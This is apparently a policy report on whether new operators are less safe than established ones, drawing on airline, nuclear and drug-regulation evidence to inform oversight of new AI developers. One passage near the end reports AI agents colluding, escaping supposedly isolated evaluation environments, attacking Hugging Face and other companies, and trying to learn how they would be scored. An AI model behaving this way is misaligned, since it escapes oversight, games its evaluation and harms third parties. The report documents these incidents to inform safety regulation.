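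A newcomer has the advantage of having no past deviations to get used to, but this may not last. The shuttle had flown only 24 missions before *Challenger*'s last launch. An AI developer that releases a model every two months would reach 24 releases in four years.

Good habits can lapse quickly. In 2001 the submarine USS *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese fishing vessel and killed nine people. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003) points out that two crew members whose job included questioning their captain had not done so, and that the ship's culture of reliability had broken down within hours. An inspector who finds excellent practices at an AI developer therefore cannot assume that staff will still follow them in a hurried week three months later.

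### Learning from one's own failures

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, tried to measure how much organisations usually learn from accidents, which these case studies don't show. They collected data on more than 4,600 orbital rocket launches by organisations in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, and used a regression to estimate how each organisation's past successes and failures changed the odds for its next launch. Past failures lowered the risk of another, while past successes made little difference. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures a year later, but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. At constant rates, they would keep 70 per cent of what they had learned from failures after three years, and 4 per cent of what they had learned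 from successes.

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents between 1983 and 1997. Airlines with more such events in the previous three years had lower rates afterwards, allowing for size, age, profits and other differences. The variety of causes mattered as well. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 types and measured variety with the formula

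variety = −Σ *P*ᵢ ln *P*ᵢ,

where *P*ᵢ is the share of causes that belong to type *i*. An airline whose accidents all have the same type of cause scores 0, and one with four equally common types scores 1.39. An increase of one standard deviation in variety across an airline's past events went with about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures. The average was about 4.

An airline executive gave an example of why an organisation might learn more from varied accidents than from similar ones. One of the airline's pilots took off without de-icing the wings, and within a year its mechanics forgot to replace covers on two engines. Two similar accidents might have led managers to blame the pilots. Because these were so different, managers looked for a common cause and found that the company was pressuring everyone to leave on time.

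This kind of research faces a serious statistical objection. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that the standard method finds learning even in random numbers, and names both studies among those that use similar methods. According to the paper, this happens because failures divide an organisation's history into stretches, each of which, except the last, is a run of successes ended by one failure. Within a stretch, the number of earlier failures is constant, so more successes always seem to lead to failure, even if the outcomes are random. A regression that counts both earlier successes and earlier failures will therefore tend to find that successes are harmful and failures are helpful.

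The same paper applies a better method to more than 111,000 American liver transplants and finds no direct evidence of learning. If anything, a patient's risk of dying within a day was higher when the hospital's previous transplant patient had also died within a day. As the paper acknowledges, this doesn't refute the earlier studies. But Madsen and Desai used the flawed design, counting cumulative successes and failures, so their contrast between the two deserves little weight. The airline result looks somewhat more reliable, since Haunschild and Sullivan used a three-year window and looked at the variety of causes, not just the number of failures. Even if that result holds, it would be wrong to assume that a developer automatically becomes safer after a failure.

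Organisations also tend to overlook near misses. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined the American airline industry, which probably studies near misses more carefully than any other. The airlines improved after accidents, but they improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016).

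### Learning from other people's

The airlines in that study improved after other companies' accidents as well as their own. This matters for entrants, who have no accidents of their own to learn from and should not have to wait for one.

The companies that most need other people's lessons may be the worst at learning from them. Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines with many types of aircraft became safer as the whole industry gained experience, while airlines with few types did not. They suggest that airlines with more varied fleets were more likely to have departments that analysed industry data, and that regulators may have pushed them harder. A new AI company with one model and a small safety team looks more like the second group. The comparison is loose, though, because the study measured fleet variety and controlled separately for airline size and age.

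Motivation also affected how railways learned from accidents. *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Dahlin and Baum, 2007) analysed the accident costs of the largest American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. When a railway's accident rate was close to its target, it learned mainly from its own experience. When the rate was well above or below the target, it learned less from its own experience and more from that of other railways. A new AI developer with no accidents and no clear target may see no need to learn from others.

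Outside investigators and regulators can push organisations to learn from accidents. Dahlin and Baum's *My Accident or Yours?* distinguishes copying another company's response to an accident from adopting an investigator's recommendations or obeying a new regulation. A company that copies has to work out what went wrong, usually from whatever its competitor chose to publish. An investigator can demand the evidence and send the findings to everyone.

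### What founders bring with them

In a 2002 paper, Damon Phillips examined what new Silicon Valley law firms inherited from older ones between 1946 and 1996. When lawyers left a firm to start another, they took clients, contacts and ways of working with them. This made the new firm more likely to survive and the old one less likely. The effect was stronger when the founder had held a senior post. Phillips measured survival, not the quality of legal work, but the mechanism should also apply to safety routines, for the same reason that experienced petty officers helped the *Carl Vinson*.

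SpaceX's early record suggests that hiring experienced staff may not be enough to make a new organisation reliable. Several of its first engineers came from established aerospace companies, yet its first three Falcon 1 launches failed. The Space Review's *All things old are new again* notes that some of the causes resembled those behind failures of rockets that had first flown decades earlier. Either the new staff had never learned the lessons of those earlier failures or the company had no routine for applying them.

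The evidence from AI developers founded by former staff of other developers is also mixed. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021, and it published its safety framework in September 2023, about three months before OpenAI published its own. So a new company can adopt a practice, at least on paper, before the company its founders left does. By Phillips's reasoning, SSI and Thinking Machines should also benefit from their founders' senior posts at OpenAI. But a chief scientist may never have run the response to a security breach, and both founders left in 2024, before AI agents could work alone for long periods.

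Founders can also bring bad habits with them. Anyone who spent years at a company that gradually came to accept a warning sign would probably accept it at the next company too. An inspector should ask what jobs the new staff have held and which of their old employers' practices they have decided to drop.

### What an industry can lend

In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. The operators at Three Mile Island never heard about the incident, and eighteen months later they also cut back the emergency cooling when the same kind of valve stuck open.

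American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within a year of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, largely so that they could learn from one another's mistakes. INPO collects reports of unusual events from every plant, works out which ones matter and sends the lessons to all members. It also inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other utilities. Chief executives hear one another's ratings in private, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. A utility with its first reactor could therefore start with lessons from other plants' mistakes and have an experienced team check whether it was repeating them.

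The arrangement suited nuclear power for reasons that may not apply to AI. Most utilities had regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by helping one another, and an accident at any plant could turn the public against them all. A strong regulator could also act if INPO's persuasion failed. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and a full account of why a model misbehaved might reveal how its developer trained it. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to share safety practices, shows that some cooperation is possible. But it opened membership to companies that already built frontier models and could show a strong commitment to safety, which would be hard for a new developer in its first year.

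Lessons from other plants also cannot replace a plant's own vigilance. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a centimetre of steel to hold in the pressure. The plant had operated for some 25 years and had belonged for more than 20 of them to INPO, the industry body through which US nuclear plants share operating experience.

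### What only its own operation can supply

A company has to learn for itself how its jobs fit together, because neither its founders nor an industry body can tell it. Rochlin and colleagues found that even sister ships differed enough that each crew had to learn its own deck. In the same way, a developer has to find out how long its security team takes to notice a stolen password, or whether the engineers who train a model read the warnings from those who test it. It also has to find out whether its managers mean what they say about stopping, which staff can only judge by watching what happens to the first person who delays a launch.

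Some of this operation can happen before the public is exposed to any risk. A new developer could hold its own workup, in which it first shuts down a small training run on a false alarm, then responds to a staged theft of weights, and then rehearses a whole release in which a tester finds a serious fault the day before launch. An inspector who watched would see who answered the phone and whether anyone overruled the tester. The exercise would need a fixed length that the company could not shorten when money ran low, because the Berkeley team noticed that even in the Navy, people who take pride in getting things done are slow to admit that they are not ready.

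## Do new operators have worse safety records than old ones?

Airlines are the best industry for checking whether newcomers have more accidents, because American authorities count both crashes and flights, and because the United States gained many new airlines at once after it deregulated the industry in 1978. Researchers have compared the new airlines with the older ones ever since and still disagree about the result.

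### Nineteen new airlines, three crashes

Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, measured death risk per flight, which is the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it:

death risk = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₖ) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of flights and each *x* is the share of passengers killed in one of *k* fatal crashes. A crash that kills everyone aboard adds 1 to the total, and one that kills a tenth of the passengers adds 0.1.

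For 1979–86 they put the risk at 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new jet airlines, about 14 times as high. Rose (1991) points out in *Fear of Flying?*, a review of the research, that the second figure is based on only three accidents that killed passengers, each on a different airline.

Luck is still unlikely to explain the difference. Three crashes and a risk of 1 in 870,000 imply that the new airlines made at most 2.6 million flights. At the established airlines' rate, that many flights would produce about 0.2 crashes in which everyone died, and the chance of three or more would be roughly 1 in 600. But the average is a poor guide to any single new airline's safety, since 16 of the 19 had perfect records.

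### Studies that found no difference

Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. They compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones over 1982–85, using maintenance spending, inspection results, near mid-air collisions and accidents. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) reports that they could not show that the newcomers were worse, and that they found weak evidence that newcomers spent relatively more on maintenance and had fewer near-collisions. Another study that Rose reviews, by Evans, implies that newcomers had slightly under half the accident rate of established airlines, other things being equal.

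Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Kanafani and Keeler counted all accidents, as did Evans, and the official definition of an accident covers everything from a crash that kills everyone to a bad fall in which one person breaks a bone. Rose notes that new airlines usually look as safe as older ones by that measure but less safe when only fatal accidents are counted. For 1979–85, Oster and Zorn found 0.90 fatal accidents per million departures among the newer jet airlines, against 0.22 among the older ones. Rose's earlier work also found that experienced airlines had fewer fatal accidents and minor incidents, but that experience had little effect on the total number of accidents.

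The studies also differ in which airlines they count as new. Kanafani and Keeler classed Southwest as new and Pacific Southwest as established, although each had flown within a single state before deregulation. They also counted Continental as new because it had recently come out of bankruptcy. World Airlines had flown charters for years before it started scheduled flights. It had two accidents in 1981–85, a rate of 51 per million departures, which implies only about 39,000 flights. Reclassifying one such airline can change the result.

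The choice of years matters for the same reason. *Airlines as Baseball Players* (Czerwinski and Barnett, 2006) examined 1983–2002 and found that established airlines were not demonstrably safer than newcomers. Barnett had co-written the 1989 paper, so this was partly a second look at an earlier result. Starting in 1983 leaves out the January 1982 Air Florida crash in Washington, which Savage attributes partly to poor certification of the airline's pilots.

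Because even a very uneven split of fatal crashes would rarely be statistically significant, Czerwinski and Barnett also tested how often each airline got into a life-threatening emergency and how often it recovered from one. The recovery test addresses the puzzle in the earlier studies, since an airline with an ordinary number of accidents but an unusually high number of deaths may be bad at recovering. They found no demonstrable weakness in recovery either. Their study is the strongest evidence against a lasting newcomer effect, though with so few crashes it could have missed a moderate difference.

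Differences in aircraft and routes complicate comparisons of operators' safety records. Small propeller aircraft crash more often than jets, and they often use airports with less navigation equipment. But the operator also matters. Rose cites a group of small commuter airlines in the Allegheny system, a network run by a larger carrier. During the 1970s, the group matched the safety record of the jet airlines, while other commuter airlines did much worse.

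### Trouble in the third year

*Aviation Safety* (1996), a report by GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, compared 79 airlines in their first five years with 203 older ones. From 1990 to 1994 the new airlines had 0.60 accidents per 100,000 departures and the older ones had 0.36.

The gap narrows after adjusting for aircraft size. New commuter airlines had 0.48 accidents per 100,000 departures, almost the same as the 0.46 for established ones. New large airlines had 1.35 against 0.30, but that rate is based on only four accidents. If each new airline had matched the older airlines in its size class, new airlines as a group would have had about 9.5 accidents. They had 13, and chance alone would produce 13 or more about one time in six.

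Incidents are more informative because there were far more of them. An incident here is an event short of an accident that affects safety, such as an engine failure or a collapsed landing gear. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Report Says Lapses In Oversight of New Airlines Illustrate “Long-standing Problems”* (1997) reproduces GAO's figures for each year of operation.

| Year of operation | Departures | Accidents | Incidents | Incidents per 100,000 departures |
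|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 223,661 | 1 | 12 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 444,170 | 2 | 42 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 536,483 | 4 | 58 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 392,231 | 4 | 33 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 565,094 | 2 | 31 | 5.5 |
| Established airlines | 50,483,336 | 180 | 2,703 | 5.4 |

New airlines had the same incident rate as old ones in their first year, twice the old airlines' rate in their third, and nearly the same rate again by their fifth. Sociologists found a similar pattern in business failures, called the liability of adolescence, but the outcome here is danger to passengers. The first-year figure is based on just twelve incidents, and each year's figure covers a somewhat different set of airlines, so the pattern is only suggestive.

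Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the safety regulator, told GAO that they did not know the cause, but their theory was that new airlines bought aircraft faster than they could train staff and maintain the fleet. The best-known case, ValuJet, fits this theory. The airline was in its third year and had grown very quickly when one of its aircraft caught fire and crashed near Miami in May 1996. GAO also mentions weak finances and hiring outside firms to do maintenance, which the FAA had raised as a concern in its review of ValuJet.

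Rose found that in the 1957–86 data, an increase in an airline's operating margin from 5 to 10 per cent was associated with about 5 per cent fewer accidents the following year and over 15 per cent fewer fatal ones. The association seemed strongest among small and medium-sized airlines and may not have existed among the largest. So evidence from at least one industry supports the worry that a company short of money will cut back on safety.

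Individual companies again differed widely from the averages. More than half of the new airlines had no incidents, and 26 of the 29 new large airlines had no accidents. Ten companies received about three-quarters of the enforcement actions the FAA began against new large airlines.

Enforcement figures have their own problem, because inspectors find more violations where they look more often. The FAA inspected new large airlines about three times as often as established ones and began about eight times as many enforcement actions against them per departure. More frequent inspection could explain some of that difference, but probably not all. The FAA inspected new and established commuter airlines about equally often, and their enforcement rates were close, at 7.0 and 6.2 per 100,000 departures.

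### The airlines had already passed a test

Before any of these new airlines could fly, the Department of Transportation assessed its managers, finances and willingness to follow rules, and the FAA then checked its manuals, aircraft and crews. The airline studies therefore measure the risk that remains after licensing. Evans thought that close scrutiny of newly certified airlines might explain their good results. If so, the finding that new airlines are about as safe as old ones supports checking newcomers and is not evidence that unchecked newcomers are safe.

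Some checks on new operators seem to end too early. GAO recommended close monitoring in the early years and more inspections for new airlines with elevated rates of safety problems. In response, the FAA planned inspection programmes tailored to each new airline and set up a national team that helps to review new airlines during certification and their first year of operation. That first year was the safest of the five in GAO's data. American trucking regulators monitor new interstate firms for a fixed 18 months, but even that period would have ended before the airlines' incident rate peaked.

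### How long AI developers took to publish a framework

No authority counts AI accidents in this way, so a comparison of AI developers has to start with what they publish. The date of a company's first safety framework is easy to check. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, according to *Published company policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. The table shows how long six developers took to publish a framework after their first model at or near the frontier.

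| Developer | Model that starts the clock | First framework | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3, June 2020 | December 2023 | 42 |
| Google | PaLM, April 2022 | May 2024 | 25 |
| Anthropic | Claude, March 2023 | September 2023 | 6 |
| xAI | Grok-1, November 2023 | draft February 2025, final August 2025 | 15 to the draft, 21 to the final version |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | February 2025 | 7 |
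| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025 | none by June 2026 | more than 16 |

OpenAI and Google have the longest completed delays, but for most of that time no developer had published a framework of this kind. If delays are counted from September 2023 at the earliest, OpenAI took three months and Google eight, and the two slowest developers are newcomers, xAI and DeepSeek. Meta's rank depends on a judgement much like the one about Southwest. Its delay would be 24 months if counted from the release of its first Llama model in February 2023.

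Being new did not prevent a company from publishing a safety policy early. METR (2025) recorded twelve developers that had published policies by March 2025, including Magic, a small start-up that makes coding tools and had not released a frontier model. METR also offers a sample framework for developers that have not yet reached the frontier, so a newcomer has little excuse for lacking a policy. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a later version of the comparison, still lists the same twelve companies.

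A published framework may also have little effect on what a company does. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, listed xAI's framework as substantially implemented in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), based on the company's own survey answers. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which a panel of seven experts graded nine companies, is much more critical. Its reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached risk threshold to a decision about release.

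By contrast, the reviewers found that the established developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework, five of them in 2026, and the reviewers trace its retreat from its pledge to pause to the February 2026 version.

### Safety reports and outside testers

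xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 without a safety report and published one about six weeks later. It did better with Grok 4.1 that November, when the report came out with the model. The report disclosed that the new model was more prone to deception and manipulation than the previous one, but it did not assign the model a risk level.

Established developers also sometimes publish reports on their models late. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models in the world, and took about three weeks to publish even a short report on it. Google had years of experience and a safety framework in force, so it almost certainly knew of the practice of publishing a report at release.

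Several other developers have published very little about the dangers of their models. The Future of Life Institute found no tests for dangerous cyber capabilities in what DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral published about their leading models. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, did report that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2 per cent on a test of finding security flaws in real software. A regulator would want to know that score, but Z.ai presented it as an achievement and did not discuss the risk.

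The companies differ more in the access they give outside testers. OpenAI gave outside testers, including the British and American government institutes, early versions of GPT-5.5 for up to about three weeks, some with the usual refusals removed. Google DeepMind and Meta also used several outside organisations, and Anthropic gave Britain's AI Security Institute early versions of Claude Opus 4.7. Z.ai said it had commissioned no such tests when it responded to the Future of Life Institute, which found no public evidence of any at xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

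Outside testing at the established developers has limits too. OpenAI's outside tests finished only after its staff had used the model widely for some time, whereas Meta's finished before wide internal use. Google DeepMind decides what the published summary contains. The reviewers also complained that almost no company, old or new, lets an independent body check its safety evaluations.

Thinking Machines, one of the newest entrants, is a counterexample. Four outside organisations tested its first model. The company did more than some companies several years older, though one company doesn't represent all newcomers.

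### The youngest companies get the worst grades

The 2026 index allows a rough comparison of companies by age. Its scores run from 0 to 4.3. The earlier scores in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The table also gives the year each company was founded, although Meta and Alibaba Cloud started as other kinds of business.

| Company | Founded | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
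|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 2.67 | 2.66 | yes |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2.31 | 2.28 | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 2.08 | 2.01 | yes |
| Meta | 2004 | 1.10 | 1.32 | yes |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 1.12 | 0.88 | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | 0.98 | 0.87 | no |
| xAI | 2023 | 1.17 | 0.65 | no |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 1.02 | 0.47 | no |
| Mistral | 2023 | not graded | 0.33 | no |

The three companies founded in 2023 rank lowest and are the only ones with failing grades. If age had nothing to do with the grades, these three would rank lowest one time in 84. This is the best evidence that newer AI developers behave worse, but it has serious weaknesses.

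The most obvious exception is Anthropic, which came first despite being the youngest of the other six. Its founders came from OpenAI, but inherited practice may not explain the result, because Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and xAI also hired its first researchers from established developers. The founders' goals for what they were building may matter more than their previous employers.

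The grades also depend heavily on disclosure. All three failing companies ignored the institute's survey, and xAI did so for the first time, which may explain part of its fall. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company does little or just discloses little, so a careful but secretive laboratory would get a bad grade. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful.

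Publishing weights may also explain some of what looks like inexperience. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents, in which open-weight models had the worst results. DeepSeek and Mistral both publish weights, but established developers such as Meta have done so too.

The index also omits most of the companies this question is about. It covers developers that had already deployed highly capable models by April 2026, so it has no grades for SSI, Thinking Machines or Moonshot. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral were each about three years old when the panel graded them. Their grades are better evidence about developers a few years into their growth than about those just starting out, and in the airline data the third year was the worst.

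### Serious incidents at experienced developers

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while the company was putting them through a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation would score them. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, add that Anthropic's agents had also escaped an internal environment that was supposed to be secure and hacked into companies.

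These are the two highest-ranked companies in the index. The panel had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence that ended on June 3, weeks before the attack. It had also criticised the whole industry for paying too little attention to what models do inside a company before release, and singled out OpenAI for finishing outside tests after its models were already in wide internal use. The grade was therefore a poor predictor of the incident, although the panel's written criticism was close to the actual weakness.

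Harm from released products is also spread across old and new companies. The reviewers cited lawsuits that accuse OpenAI's and Google's chatbots of contributing to suicides, and a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety. They gave xAI a failing grade for current harms, citing reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors. Ranking the four companies by experience would not give their ranking by harm.

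### Capability, use and disclosure

A simple count of serious incidents would probably make the established developers look worse, but three differences between the groups bias that count.

Established developers have more capable models than newcomers. A newcomer may owe its clean record to its model's limits, since an agent that can't break into another company's computers won't do so, however careless its developer is. The newcomer could lose that protection with its next version. The difference is like that between small propeller aircraft and jets, except that an AI developer can replace all its models in a month.

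Established developers' models also do far more work than newcomers' models. Suppose an established developer's agents work 100 million hours in a year and cause ten serious incidents, while a newcomer's agents work one million hours and cause none. At the established developer's rate, the newcomer should expect 0.1 serious incidents a year, so it would have none in about nine years out of ten. Even at three times that rate, it would have none in about three years out of four.

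Disclosure also affects the count. The public knows how many agents joined the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had records of what its agents did and METR was able to investigate. A similar event at a company with poorer records might never have become public.

Disclosure therefore makes an established developer look safer by raising its grades in an index based on published documents, and less safe by raising its incident count. Having more capable and more widely used models raises that count further. A regulator would probably overestimate the danger from newcomers by looking only at the grades, and underestimate it by looking only at known incidents.

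The airline studies became more useful when researchers could calculate rates per flight and count minor incidents. GAO could see a pattern by year of operation because it had 2,879 incidents to analyze, compared with only 201 accidents. AI regulators could ask every developer, old and new, how many hours its agents work and how many times they get past a restriction. GAO warned in 1988 that airlines reported incidents inconsistently and that there might still be too few incidents to compare individual companies. Common definitions would help make AI developers' reports consistent. Grouping developers by years since their first frontier model would help with small numbers, as GAO later did by grouping airlines by years of operation.

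## How do drug regulators treat a company that has never had a drug approved?

A drug regulator can admit a new company without knowing whether new companies are riskier than established ones, because it judges each drug before anyone can sell it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the same kind of proof for a company's first drug as for its fiftieth. Regulators call the company or institution that applies to test or sell a drug its sponsor. A sponsor's history officially matters at only a few points in the process, but researchers have found that it also affects how quickly the FDA approves a drug.

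### Trials with growing numbers

Suppose a start-up has a compound that lowers blood pressure in animals. Before giving it to a person, the company must send the FDA the animal results, its manufacturing method, a plan for the first trial and the qualifications of the doctors who will run it. The FDA then has 30 days to object. An ethics board must also approve the trial, and the volunteers must give informed consent.

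The sponsor does not need to have run a trial before. The doctors' experience counts, but a start-up can recruit experienced doctors or pay a contract research organisation, which runs trials for others.

Trials then go through three phases. Phase 1 usually tests the drug in 20 to 80 people to find its side effects and a tolerable dose. Phase 2 gives the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand patients and usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, assigning patients at random.

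This order exposes few people while the drug is least understood. As the number of people grows, rare harms also become easier to detect. We can apply the same calculation to patients that showed how little an AI developer's clean releases can prove. If nobody in a trial had a particular side effect, the calculation gives the highest risk of that side effect still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence.

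| Phase | Patients in this example | Highest risk compatible with no cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 in 17 |
| 2 | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A company that has never sold a drug can still recruit 3,000 patients for a trial, and each patient is a separate observation. It can therefore prove far more than an AI developer can with ten releases that had no safety incidents.

### The application and its fee

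If phase 3 goes well, the start-up files a marketing application. FDA statisticians can redo the sponsor's analysis using data on individual patients, so they don't have to trust an unknown company's analysis. The law requires substantial evidence that the drug works, and the FDA also has to judge it safe enough for its intended use. A company's earlier drugs cannot supply that evidence, so even a company with an excellent record has to run trials of each new drug.

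FDA makes one concession to small newcomers by waiving the fee for their first application. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists that fee as $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data in fiscal year 2027. Under FDA guidance, the company must have fewer than 500 employees, including those of any affiliate, and no approved drug on the market. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a large firm cannot get the waiver by setting up a small subsidiary. A company can use the waiver only once, even if it later withdraws the application.

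A company that gets the waiver still has to provide the same evidence. The FDA loses little income, because it collects a total set by formula and can raise other companies' fees the following year, so established companies in effect help pay for the review of newcomers.

The small-business waiver has no wealth test. The FDA's separate waivers for companies that cannot afford the fee generally require less than $20 million in working capital. An AI regulator that wanted to help poor entrants should copy the working-capital test, since a company like SSI can raise billions of dollars before it has a product.

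### The factory visit

The FDA also decides whether to inspect the plants that will make the drug. FDA's *Inspection Acceptable?*, an archived handbook page, lists the main reasons for an inspection under an earlier policy. One was that the drug would be the applicant's first approval. Others were a new kind of molecule, a narrow margin between a helpful and a harmful dose, past manufacturing problems, and a long gap since the company's last inspection. The agency could not assume that a first-time applicant's factory was in order, so it inspected these companies for much the same reason as those with a bad record.

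In 2003 FDA deleted some of its fixed product categories and gave local offices more freedom to make decisions based on what they currently knew about a firm, according to its *Changes to Compliance Program*. The agency's current instructions, *Preapproval Inspections* (2026), took effect in August and tell staff to weigh the risks of each plant and product, including the plant's inspection history, recalls and complaints.

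On every visit, inspectors check that the plant is ready for commercial production, that it works as the application describes and that its data are reliable. If nobody has inspected the plant before, they also have reason to examine its protection against contamination. They have reason to review how the plant investigates failures and complaints if no earlier inspection covered those procedures.

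Inspectors also assess a plant's commitment to quality in drug development on its first preapproval inspection. They repeat the assessment from time to time, and after major changes to the quality system, the management team or the corporate structure. An AI regulator could likewise reassess developers after major changes. An established developer's record loses some of its value when the developer replaces its leadership or merges its safety team into a product division, so it makes sense to inspect that developer partly as if it were new.

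The inspection history belongs to the plant, which may have a different owner from the drug. A start-up can hire a contract manufacturer that the FDA has inspected many times, while a large company's new factory has no history. The agency can also skip a visit if records, a remote assessment or a trusted foreign regulator's report give it enough information. A good record can therefore let a company avoid an inspection but not a clinical trial. If a plant fails its first inspection, the company cannot sell the drug made there until the FDA confirms that the problems are fixed.

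Inspectors may also visit the hospitals and clinics that ran the trials, to compare patients' records with the data in the application. These visits matter most when the agency has no other way to judge a sponsor's honesty.

### After approval

Even a good phase 3 trial misses some dangers. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, there is about a three in four chance that it won't appear in a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people. Companies must therefore keep collecting reports of harm after approval and report serious, unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days. The agency can require new warnings or further studies, or withdraw the drug. First-time and experienced sponsors have the same duties.

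### When to stop gathering evidence

Drug regulators apply the same formal test to every company, but the time they take may differ. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, asked whether a regulator with no bias towards big companies would still approve their drugs faster. Economists had usually attributed such an advantage to regulatory capture.

Carpenter treated approval as a decision about when to stop gathering evidence. The regulator watches the harm that builds up in trials:

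*X*(*t*) = *μt* + *σz*(*t*).

Here *X*(*t*) is the harm observed by time *t*, *μ* is the drug's true danger, *σ* measures how noisy the trials are and *z*(*t*) is a random term. The regulator cannot see *μ*, so it starts with a guess and updates it as results come in. Its remaining uncertainty is

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1/*s* + *t*/*σ*²),

where *s* is its uncertainty at the start.

Carpenter shows that the regulator should usually keep waiting even after the drug's estimated danger falls below the benefit of approval. An approval is hard to take back without damaging the agency's reputation, and another month of data might reveal a problem. The estimated danger therefore has to fall below a limit that is strict at first and relaxes as uncertainty shrinks.

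In the model, some companies are more careful than others, so each company raises or lowers the danger of all its drugs by its own amount. The regulator learns about this amount from every drug the company submits, so it starts with less uncertainty about a company that has submitted drugs before.

As a simplified example, suppose a regulator's uncertainty about a drug's own danger is 1. An unknown company adds another 1 and a thoroughly familiar company adds nothing, so *s* is 2 for the unknown company's drug and 1 for the familiar company's. Let *σ*² be 4 and measure time in months.

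| Uncertainty the regulator will accept | Familiar company | Unknown company | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 months | 6 months | 50% |
| 0.1 | 36 months | 38 months | 6% |

Both rows have a gap of two months. In this example, being unknown costs a company a fixed amount of evidence, which matters a lot when the regulator decides on little information and hardly at all when it insists on a great deal. (Carpenter's actual rule also depends on how dangerous the drug appears, so these are not predictions of real review times.)

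Familiarity can help even a company with a somewhat below-average safety record. In the model, such a company can get approval before an unknown one whose drug has identical trial results, particularly when approval comes early. The regulator expects more danger from the known company but is surer of its estimate. This advantage disappears if the company's reputation is bad enough.

The model explains how an honest regulator could end up favouring established companies, but this still harms smaller ones. Carpenter points out that a large company can survive a delay that might bankrupt a start-up. He also cites research by Thomas on the 1962 law that required companies to prove their drugs were effective as well as safe. Thomas found that the law reduced new products more at small companies than at large ones, even though it applied to both.

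### The advantage of arriving first

In Carpenter's model, large companies also have an advantage because they have more money to enter new areas early, as Burroughs Wellcome did when it developed AZT, the first AIDS drug. Patients press the FDA hardest when their disease has no treatment. Once a first drug is available, the pressure falls, so a second drug may wait longer for approval even if it is better.

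*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Zucker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2010) extends this argument. In its model, the first companies in a market can get better treatment than later ones with superior products, either because companies capture the regulator or because the regulator is responding to organised patients.

This pressure would probably also favour established developers in frontier AI. Customers who already have several good models have little reason to lobby for another company's first release. A new developer's safer model could therefore face a slower review than the riskier models already on the market did.

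### Better evidence, better paperwork or more trust

Olson (1997), in *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval*, studied applications from 1990 to 1992 and found that the company behind a drug affected how long the review took, even after allowing for differences between drugs. Companies that spent relatively more on research and companies that were less diversified got faster reviews. Carpenter, summarizing the same study, adds that companies with more employees and more past applications also got faster approvals. Olson attributed this to the FDA using such features as signals of quality that it could not observe directly.

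Carpenter and colleagues studied a longer period in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, which covers 766 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. They attributed large companies' advantage mainly to the FDA's familiarity with them and to their early entry into disease markets. The familiarity effect was stronger after mergers, when one company took over another's history of submissions. The advantage may not be permanent, since Olson found in a 1999 study that it had disappeared in recent years.

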